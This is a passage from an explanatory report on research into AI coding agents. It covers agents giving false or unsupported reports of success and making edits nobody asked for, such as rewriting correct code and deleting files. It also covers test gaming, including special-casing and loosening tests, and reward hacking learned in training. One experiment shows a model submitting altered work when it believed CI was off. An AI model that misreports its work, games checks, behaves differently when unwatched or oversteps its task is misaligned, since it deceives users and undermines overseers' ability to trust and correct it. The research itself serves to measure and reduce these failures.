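The true share of false reports that overstate success is probably lower than 69.3%. The sample contains only false claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted, and users are more likely to notice a feature that still fails than a wrong explanation of why it failed.

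### What happens after a challenge

Yang and colleagues also measured the work that followed, in up to 286 cases. Dealing with the disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded time (median 5.57). A minority of long cases raised the average time, with a tenth of cases taking more than 32 minutes.

The recorded time covers the agent's responses and commands. It leaves out the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may be reading, testing or typing, so it doesn't measure human labour. It also includes work the agent would have had to do even if its report had been accurate. The agent with the pull request would still have had to push the changes to the right place, but the user wouldn't have had to discover that they were missing.

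Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these sessions, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The rate was still 30.71% after excluding the messages that first challenged a claim. In many cases the software was also still broken, so the false report may not be what annoyed them.

### More than a third of sampled reports

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from the SWE-chat records, whether or not the user had complained. They took one report from each session where possible, leaving 435 after exclusions. One author compared the reports with the agents' records, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%).

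A claim counted as an error if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them. The lack of a test wasn't enough by itself. Some errors were small. For example, one agent reported a list with "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button to see more entries.

Most individual claims were accurate, but the published detection scores imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims with a clear verdict, or roughly one in five, were false or unsupported. These were concentrated in relatively few reports. Of the 162 affected reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so those 57 must contain at least two thirds of the 484.

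### Detecting false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives a report and the earlier records, but not the user's later reaction. It picks out each claim that the records can confirm or refute, checks it against those records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

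| | Precision: share of flagged claims that were false or unsupported | Recall: share of false or unsupported claims it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| Simple request | 78.75% | 59.71% |

FaithDetector caught about 421 of the 484 claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple request caught about 289 and raised 78. In one of FaithDetector's false alarms, an agent claimed that an installation command had created a certain file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked.

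Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may be somewhat too high, because the annotations could share errors with the detector. They have also tested the detector only on SWE-chat sessions.

An earlier study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), had much less success with language models as judges. It looked for *false success*, where an agent says a task is complete although the state of its environment shows otherwise. The agents were working on simulated tasks, such as customer service. Given one run with a false success and one without, even the best judge identified the false success only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing language misled the judges, which didn't check what had changed. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 83% on the same tasks.

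The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't show that FaithDetector's method explains the difference. But Advani's result is a reason to have a judge compare each claim with the records rather than give its overall impression of a run.

### Why the published rates differ

Estimates of how often agents misreport their work range from under 2% to over a third. One of the low estimates comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, who compared the descriptions of agents' pull requests with the code. The studies counted different things:

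| Study | What counts | Out of | Who or what detects it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 work reports | People checking the records | 37.24% |
| Transluce, all cases | A misleading claim anywhere in the session | SWE-chat sessions | A language model | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | An inaccurate self-report | 16,118 episodes of pushback | The developer who objects, then a language model | 22.58% |
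| Transluce, severe cases | A blatant claim, or one with serious consequences | SWE-chat sessions | A language model, with a second one to refute it | 1.8% |
| Gong and colleagues | A description clearly at odds with the code | 23,247 pull requests | A scoring formula | 1.7% |

The 22.58% of complaints amounts to about 3,640 episodes across 20,574 sessions, so developers objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions. That is about half the rate in Yang's sample of reports, as one would expect if users miss many false claims or don't mention them. The two samples cover partly different tools and periods, however, so the gap doesn't measure how many false claims users miss.

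The 37.24% figure is higher than the 1.8% figure mainly because it includes less serious errors. A small error like "infinite scroll" can count towards the first but would rarely count towards the second. Yang's rate and Transluce's total rate are similar, and both include minor errors. But Yang and colleagues judged one report per session, while Transluce judged all the agent's messages, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

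Gong's formula is much coarser. It compares the length of the description with the size of the change, the file types mentioned with those the agent edited, and the wording with the type of task. It can't detect whether tests passed. On 600 pull requests that people had also judged, it found only 55% of the clearly misleading descriptions.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests that the formula flagged, compared with 80.0% of the others. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The lower acceptance rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were punishing false claims.

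### Overselling work that is hard to check

All these studies depend on records that show whether a claim is true. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the April 2026 post from Redwood Research, was mostly concerned with work where claims are hard to check, such as open-ended research projects. He coined the term *apparent-success-seeking* for a general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects it comes from a collection of habits that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent plan to deceive.

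In one example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a program interruptible and convert it to *asynchronous* code, which can do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model hadn't made the program interruptible or done any testing. In its report, it described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it hadn't.

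He also required an agent to print a sentence saying it had completed a whole checklist before it could stop. Sometimes it printed the sentence without completing the checklist. Asking a second agent to review the work helped, but the first agent's write-up often led the reviewer to overestimate how much had worked. Reviewers did better when he told them which kind of cheating to look for.

Long unsupervised runs like Greenblatt's are unusual, and he expects far fewer problems when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He also notes that some of these failures may be due to the models' limited ability. These are one user's observations, and he gives no count of how many runs went well.

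He thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance that it would virtually disappear at about 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models of the time. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling, and he thought similar problems would very likely persist in work whose quality even experts often disagree about.

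The year isn't over, but Anthropic measured a drop in plainly false reports between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, which fits his forecast for the problems that are easiest to measure. The drop is little evidence about research that nobody can check quickly.

### What the agent had seen

A false claim can arise in three ways that look the same to the user. Suppose the booking agent reports that all tests pass when two of them fail. It may have seen the failures and left them out. It may never have run the tests. Or it may have run them in an old copy of the project, where they do pass, and mistakenly taken the result to apply to the current version.

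Greenblatt describes an agent that ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors and failed, but the agent told him only that the task was done. When he later found that the machines didn't work properly and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed. Agents may also invent a missing result. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes several models that couldn't download a file, made one themselves and presented it as the download.

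*AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building or improving other agents. In six reports on newly built agents, the coding agents made claims that the records contradicted. In four of these, the coding agent vouched for code whose final version it had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

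The agent that reported "Done" after 225 passing tests may have made an honest mistake. The push succeeded, and the agent seems to have taken that as proof that the changes had reached the pull request. Transluce doesn't rate such a mistake as severe if the agent had some basis for its belief, such as a log it misunderstood. This exception doesn't cover invented results that have no source in the records.

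The records can usually show whether a check ran and what it returned, but not how the agent interpreted the result. Even an immediate admission, like the one about the asynchronous code, leaves this uncertain. Greenblatt takes it as a sign that the model may have known "at some level" that the work was incomplete, but he can't tell whether it had this in mind when it wrote the report.

Users can trust an agent's report more when it admits a failure. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted the work was only partly done or had failed.

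## Edits beyond what was asked

An agent can do everything the user asked, report it accurately, and still change things that the user wanted left alone. *Overreach* means changes or actions by an agent that go beyond what the user asked for. Suppose the owner of the booking site asks an agent to correct the long-stay discount, where `nights == 7` should be `nights >= 7`. The repair takes one character, but the agent could overreach in several ways:

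- It makes the repair, but also rewrites the function or adds a weekend rate that nobody requested.
- A colleague has already made the repair, and the agent edits the function anyway.
- The owner misreads an invoice and complains that the discount is still wrong, and the agent changes correct code.
- It acts outside the files that the task involves, e.g. by deleting an old backup.

Overreach accounts for 10.20% of developers' complaints, but this figure probably understates how often agents do unrequested work. About 15% of the candidate episodes that Tang and colleagues discarded involved an unrequested action that the developer showed no sign of minding.

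### Extra code in a repair

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured unnecessary changes by putting one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In one function that needed a change to a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Across the models tested, the unnecessary changes in working repairs amounted to about 19.5% of the function's length. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced this to 13.1%, and slightly more of the repairs worked.

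Developers don't always write the smallest possible repair either. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared 7,660 successful patches from 18 models with the developers' own patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation another 13%, and a reviewer may welcome both.

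To find unneeded code, the researchers removed each block of a patch separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. This measure can mislabel needed code when the tests have gaps. For example, it would count code that excludes August from a discount as unneeded if no test covered August. A second version also counted a block as needed if it had the same effect as the developer's patch. This reversed the result, with agents' share of unneeded code 4.5 percentage points higher than developers', but it favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard.

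Agents therefore seem to write about as much unneeded code as developers do on these tasks. Reviewers still have to check the agents' unneeded code, because 89% of the blocks that Goel and colleagues probed changed the program's behavior, for example by swallowing an exception.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

Old bug reports often stay open after a fix, so an agent may be asked to fix a bug that no longer exists. In March 2026, ETH SRI, a research lab at ETH Zurich, gave agents 235 such reports. The right response was to leave the program alone, though adding tests or documentation was acceptable. GPT-5.4 mini responded correctly in 24% of cases. When the lab told it to check whether the bug still existed, and to change nothing if it didn't, the rate rose to 77%. Telling it to reproduce the bug before fixing it, without saying it could leave the program alone, raised the rate only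 to 30%.

A later paper from the same group, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested 200 fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified. With only the bug report as a prompt, agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The wording again made a large difference to how often agents correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
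|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 88.5% | 80.5% |

The two studies used different tasks, which may be why GPT-5.4 mini started at 24% in one and 60.5% in the other. Needless editing was even more common in a smaller experiment. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models 50 times each on bugs that were already fixed, and the models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

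Agents often edited the code even after discovering that the bug was gone. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs under the last two instructions in the table, but it left the code alone much more often when the instruction presented that as an acceptable result.

Giving an agent permission to stop without editing makes it more likely to leave a bug in place when an earlier fix didn't work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 bugs with faulty patches. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of cases when it had only the bug report, and in 93.6% when it had permission to stop. The instruction reduces needless edits, but it doesn't make the agent good at judging whether a bug is fixed.

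### Requests to keep improving the code

*Refactoring* means restructuring code without changing what it does, and it has no obvious end point. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether agents would tell a user when nothing useful remained to be done. They gave Codex and Claude Code 60 Java codebases, of which 50 were small textbook algorithms and 10 were highly graded student projects. A simulated user then asked for refactoring ten times without saying what to change.

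The five models left the code unchanged after only 454 of the 3,000 requests. Most of the improvement in measured code quality came from the first request. Later rounds mainly added code and made its parts more dependent on each other. Before they first stopped making changes, the models had rewritten code equal to 8 to 31 times the size of the original on the algorithms, and 0.5 to 0.9 times on the much larger student projects.

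Some agents stopped editing and then started again. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, at about the third request on average, but as the requests continued, it rewrote the equivalent of another 6.7 times the original code. GPT-5.4 never stopped on the algorithms before the tenth request.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents edited code in the same turn in which they said no change was needed. The paper's figure for Opus 4.8 on the student projects is 71.7% of the turns containing such a statement. That figure is doubtful because the researchers identified the statements with a keyword search. Across the study, the search flagged about 600 turns, and the agent had edited the code in roughly 170 of them. The researchers count those 170 as errors when they rate the accuracy of the search, but as contradictions when they rate the agents. An agent that made one small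 edit and called the rest of the code clean could count as contradicting itself.

The user asked for every round of edits, so the model was following instructions more than overstepping them. Jiang and colleagues chose the scenario as a worst case, and most experienced developers would stop asking for edits. But people who can't read the code may take each new round as a sign that the program still needed work.

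### Complaints about correct code

Users sometimes complain about code that works. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), simulated users told agents that correct work was wrong, without giving a case that failed. In one set of coding sessions, four Gemini models edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints. In one example, an agent rewrote code that had passed all 153 tests, and three of them then failed. Such damage was much less common than needless editing. The two models with published figures broke working code after 5.0% and 7.9% of the complaints.

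Bui reduced the needless edits by having the agent keep a private record. Before reading the user's next message, the agent lists its main claims about the work, with its evidence for and confidence in each. If the agent is confident about a claim and the user's complaint is vague, it keeps the code and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it. With this record, the models edited files after 23% to 50% of mistaken complaints.

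The agent has to write the record before it reads the user's criticism. In a separate test with reports and calculations, 58% of the work was acceptable after the criticism when the agent kept no record, 65% when it wrote the record after reading the criticism, and 89% when it wrote the record before. Bui thinks an agent that has already read the criticism writes a record that agrees with it.

Simply telling an agent to stand firm is riskier. Under rules of that kind, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of *valid* bug reports on unfinished work. With the record, it attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. These results come from small samples, simulated users and one family of models, and real users often mix correct and mistaken points in the same message.

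### Changes outside the task

The broadest set of rates comes from Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of about 7,400 simple tasks, such as writing one function, moving it to another file or running it. It compares the repository before and after each task. Two of the agent set-ups show how much the results vary:

| Unintended change | Type of task | OpenHands with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
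|---|---|---|---|
| Altered the function's written description | Writing code | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Altered a function's body | Managing files | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Modified unrelated files | Managing files | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Deleted files without being asked | Managing files | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Left unrequested files behind | Running or testing code | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | Running or testing code | 16.5% | 28.0% |

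The changes vary widely in seriousness. In the first row, the agent reworded the description inside the function, which doesn't affect how the program runs. Many of the files left behind were drafts and test scripts. Some of the deletions happened when the agent had to remove a misplaced file and chose the wrong one, which is a mistake in carrying out the task, not an attempt to do more than the user asked. The models are more than a year old. The rate of changes also depended on the harness. GPT-5 altered descriptions in 59.3% of cases in OpenHands but 31.0% in Agno.

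General written rules about staying within the task helped little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate across all 11 kinds of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% in one harness and from 18.2% to 17.0% in another. Do and colleagues had more success with narrow tools, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function. When a second model chose the tools and rules for each task, the averages fell to 6.1% and 12.3%. These averages also include failures other than unrequested edits, such as not reading a necessary file.

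A more specific statement of what the agent may touch seems to work better than general rules. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested harmless requests that left room for unauthorised actions, such as wiping an old backup of login details. When the request spelled out the permitted scope, Claude Code never exceeded it. Without that statement, it did so in 17.1% of matched cases. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across several agents and models. Both benchmarks use situations designed to tempt the agent, so neither rate describes everyday use. (A later section covers agents that destroyed data belonging to people who don't program.)

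### Training, obedience and vague requests

Test-based training could encourage overreach as well as test gaming, though most overreach isn't test gaming because the extra edits don't make a check pass. In training tasks made from old pull requests, the original code always fails the tests, so an agent must change something to earn the reward. It can also make unnecessary changes and still earn the reward, unless they break a test. Both ETH SRI and Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this kind of training causes the needless edits to code whose bugs were already fixed.

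Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to repair functions, using either a reward for passing the tests or one that also penalised unnecessary changes. In working repairs, the excess changes came to 18.9% of the function's length with the test-only reward and 5.0% with the penalty. The share of successful repairs was slightly higher with the penalty (78.2%, compared with 73.5%). The experiment shows that a reward can train a model to make fewer unnecessary changes. It doesn't show that the test-only reward caused the excess, because it didn't compare the model before and after training.

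Doug Seven, who builds AI coding tools, puts more of the blame on the request. In *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026), he argues that "fix this bug" implies there is a bug, and that many junior engineers would also change something to avoid returning empty-handed. The jump from 24% to 77% shows that the model could already do what the researchers wanted, but training may still explain why it needed permission. A model rarely rewarded for leaving code alone may not treat that as success until told to.

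Coding agents can also make large rewrites when they follow instructions that are clear but out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the projects contained a file of standing instructions that no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, Codex CLI rewrote no existing code. Claude Code rewrote none with or without the sentence.

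Different kinds of overreach probably have different causes. Training on tasks that always require a change may plausibly explain why models edit code whose bug is already fixed, but it explains less about why agents give in to mistaken complaints. Jiang and colleagues link this compliance to training on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. Extra code in an otherwise necessary repair is weak evidence for either explanation, since developers' own patches contain about as much of it.

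## Telling trained-in gaming from ordinary error

When an agent makes a bad change, the user usually can't tell from the change alone whether training caused it. Suppose the owner of the booking site finds that an agent has loosened a test. An eight-night stay at a rate of 100 should cost 720, but the test now also accepts 800. At least seven causes could explain this edit:

| Cause | What might have happened | Evidence for it |
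|---|---|---|
| Trained-in gaming | The test kept failing, and training had made loosening tests more probable in that situation | The agent had already worked out the right repair |
| Lack of ability | The agent misread the discount rule and believed that 800 was correct | It makes the same mistake when there are no tests |
| Vague request | The owner asked only for CI to be green by Friday | A clearer request prevents the edit |
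| Lost context | The owner had explained the rule, but the harness dropped that message to save space | The message is missing from what the model received |
| Conflicting instructions | An old instruction file gives the discount only for stays of exactly seven nights | Correcting the file prevents the edit |
| Harness bug | The agent repaired the function, but the harness never saved the repair, so the test still failed | The log shows an edit that didn't reach the file |
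| Habit copied from human code | Programmers often loosen a test that fails for no clear reason | A version of the model without reward training does the same |

Several causes can also act together. For example, a lost message can make an easy task impossible, which makes a trained-in habit of gaming more likely to show. Separating these causes matters because users can correct an instruction file or write a clearer request, but only the model's developer can change its training.

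### Faults in the harness

Users may blame the model for errors caused by its harness. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), all closed by December 2025. They worked out the cause of each bug from the report and the discussion below it. Only 385 bugs (10.0%) came from the model's own behaviour, such as ignoring instructions or producing incorrect output. Failed connections to other services caused 21.4%, and faulty configuration or installation caused 15.9%.

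Some harness bugs could easily look like gaming or a false report. In 38 cases, the harness removed critical information when it shortened a long conversation. In 151 cases, a status message didn't match what had happened. One Codex user found that the tool displayed a patch as text and never applied it. If the agent then said the bug was fixed, its report would be false even though the model had written the right repair.

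The 10.0% may understate the share of bad changes that models cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that people tend to report failures that stop their work, but tolerate or correct poor output that doesn't. The study also generally didn't count a model's occasional wrong answer as a bug.

### How much one symptom can show

An invented example shows how little a single edit reveals. Suppose that gaming is behind 10% of an agent's bad changes. Suppose also that the agent weakens an assertion in 20% of the gaming cases and in 4% of the others. Among 1,000 bad changes, the numbers would be:

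| | Bad changes | Of these, with a weakened assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 100 | 20 |
| Any other cause | 900 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 56 |

Gaming accounts for 20 of the 56 weakened assertions, or about 36%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 0.02 / 0.056 ≈ 0.36

Finding the weakened assertion therefore raises the probability of gaming from 10% to 36%, but another cause is still more likely. The result depends on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured for real projects. If the other causes led to a weakened assertion in 10% of cases instead of 4%, the probability of gaming would be 18%.

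Repeated errors are stronger evidence of gaming than a single error. In the original example, the odds of gaming are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the edit. A weakened assertion is five times as common in gaming cases, so it raises the odds to 5 to 9. A second one would raise them to 25 to 9, a probability of 74%, if the two were independent. They often aren't, because an agent that follows an outdated instruction file will make the same mistake in every test it touches. Different errors that all help the tests pass, such as a loosened assertion, a skipped test and a swallowed exception, are stronger evidence than the same error repeated, since one misunderstanding is less likely to produce all three.

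Even so, the finished code is biased evidence. An honest agent that runs the tests will correct many of the mistakes that make them fail, but nothing prompts it to correct mistakes that help them pass, so the remaining errors will tend to favour a pass. The session record is better evidence because it shows whether the agent loosened the test right after a failure, and whether it had already found the proper repair. But the cause is often unclear from the record too, as it was for nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues studied.

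### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Researchers can rule out some of the other causes by designing the task themselves. *ImpossibleBench* does this by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the test passes only if it returns 3. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so no ordinary answer can pass both.

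The tasks include short algorithm problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and repairs to larger projects from SWE-bench. For the repairs, the researchers checked that both the original solution and the unchanged program failed the altered tests. Agents could read and edit the tests, but they were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed one. An agent that passes has almost always broken these instructions, and a vague request is a poor explanation for doing so.

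On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48% and OpenAI's o3 passed 39%. All of these models date from 2025. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%, so the type of task matters a great deal. The prompt and the option to stop also had large effects on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
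|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The loosest LiveCodeBench prompt told the agent to follow the description *and* pass all the tests, which was impossible to do honestly. Special-casing the tests at least let the agent pass them, so the conflicting instructions could explain much of the cheating under that prompt. They explain less of the cheating under the strict prompt, where o3 still cheated on 33% of these tasks.

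The strict prompt told agents to stop if a test was flawed, but the harness kept reporting the failed tests and prompting them to try again. Once agents could end the task, the two OpenAI models cheated much less, which suggests that the lack of this option caused much of their cheating. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. With read-only tests, agents did about as well on those tasks as with full access, though they could still special-case the tests. Allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. This fits Anthropic's observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually special-cased tests after honest attempts had failed.

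Some of this cheating would harm users more than the rest. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed a bug in scikit-learn, then found that a test required something that can't be true in Python. It reversed the assertion and said so in its report. This broke an explicit instruction, but the program and the new test were both correct. In a Django task, a test required one error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created a value that counts as equal to any string. In a real project, that value could make later comparisons succeed when they should fail.

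An agent's explanation doesn't always show whether it was gaming a test or made an ordinary error. Claude Opus 4.1, asked to stop Django from relying on two outdated setting names, at first correctly gave the new names priority. After a test failed, it gave the old names priority and justified the change as backward compatibility. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

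In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in a variety of ways, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. The paper doesn't investigate where the cheating comes from, but the researchers take this difference as a sign that model size alone is unlikely to explain the behaviour, which leaves differences in data and training as plausible causes.

Most tasks in users' repositories can be solved without cheating. If one task in 200 had a contradictory test, a model that cheated on half of those tasks would cheat on one task in 400. It might also cheat on difficult tasks that can be solved, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

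### Changing one fact at a time

Another way to find out why an agent cheats is to restart it just before it does so and change one fact. In one such experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, had to make a dashboard's charts load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The CI test for speed and appearance was temporarily off. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by altering the charts, noted that CI wouldn't catch the change, and marked the pull request as ready.

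The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before that decision. When a message said the test was running again, the model no longer submitted the altered charts. A message saying the test was still off made little difference, so the model wasn't just responding to a reminder. Lack of ability doesn't explain the altered charts either, because the model acted properly when it expected the test to catch them.

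A second run of the same task ended similarly, but for a different reason. The computer was overloaded, so the speed measurements varied widely, but none was under 150 milliseconds. The model estimated that the charts would load fast enough on a quieter machine and marked the work as ready. After a restart, it did this in 73 of 96 attempts with the CI test off and in 55 of 57 with the test on. It seems to have reasoned its way to treating the work as good enough, and the prospect of a check didn't make this less likely. In both runs, the user would have received a pull request that was marked as ready but didn't meet the requirements.

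The same model also had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required it to treat 7 as not prime. The model special-cased this test more than ten times as often when failing one test meant losing the whole reward as when it would still get credit for the other five. In one version, letting the model ask the user a question reduced the rate of special-casing from 12.2% to 0.4%.

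These experiments show what influences the model during a session, but not how it came to behave that way. A model could also learn from human writing that people cut corners when nobody checks. A developer who suspects that a vague request or a lost message caused the problem can test this the same way, by restoring the files, correcting that one thing, and running the task several times. A single rerun isn't enough, because agents vary from run to run.

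### The same model before and after training

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning helps separate the effects of that training from habits copied from human code, because both versions have learned from the same code. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. On altered LiveCodeBench tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, which it hadn't trained on, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. On the SWE-bench tasks, the rate rose only slightly.

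Some copies of the model also received a set of written principles before the reward training, including one never to game an evaluation. These copies learned the principles well enough to game a set of non-coding tasks less often, but they still learned to cheat on the coding tasks during the reward training. Continuing to reward the principles during that training didn't reduce the cheating either.

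*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) reports similar results in four other open models. The researchers trained the models on difficult programming-contest problems, using a check with known loopholes. For example, a program could stop the test run early and signal success. A stricter check, which did not affect the reward, ran the program separately and compared its answers directly. The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the first check and failed the second.

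The models had first read invented documentation describing the facts about the test software that made the tricks possible. The training prompt didn't mention hacking. In all four models, the pass rate on the leaky check rose above the rate on the strict one, and the known tricks accounted for most of the gap. In another version of the experiment, the prompt described the tricks and sometimes prohibited them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

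Both experiments show that rewarding a model through a flawed check can cause gaming. They don't show how much of the gaming in commercial models comes from such rewards, because the researchers deliberately used tasks with loopholes and, in the second experiment, gave the model knowledge of the tricks. Companies try to remove such loopholes, though Anthropic's audit of its desktop tasks suggests that many can remain.

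Hu and colleagues also found that agents can copy gaming from code they are shown. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 three submissions for other tasks, written by a Qwen model that had learned to hack. Confirmed hacks then made up 51.5% of Opus 4.7's own submissions, and 84.9% with ten examples. GPT-5.5's rate stayed below 1%. An agent working in a repository that already contains gamed code may therefore produce more of it, even if it didn't learn that particular trick in training. The difference between the two models suggests that an agent's readiness to copy the trick may still depend on training.

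### Models that follow their grader

An agent can loosen a test out of habit, without any idea of who or what will score its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) specifically examined whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. The study used versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

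The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
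|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies had the same request and harness, and nearly the same abilities, so these can't readily explain the difference between them. The difference grew during the run, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its grader. A broader set of 14 coding evaluations, which included style choices such as the type of quotation marks, showed the same trend on average, though it was stronger in some than in others.

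The researchers applied the same method to gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and to copies of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating copies. Training a model to game tests may therefore make it more attentive to graders in general.

The o3 versions in this study were not the model that OpenAI released, and their beliefs about the grader were artificial. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after verifiable-reward training. The effect didn't appear. The replication was a project for a training course and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that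 all test-based training makes models follow their graders.

The variety of training tasks might explain part of the difference. A line that returns 2 for one leap-year test helps on a single task, while working out what a grader checks can help on many. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reasoning about the grader more likely to spread, even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could help developers find the tasks that encourage gaming, but they require access to the training run, which users of commercial models don't have.

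## The cost of reviewing plausible code in companies and open source

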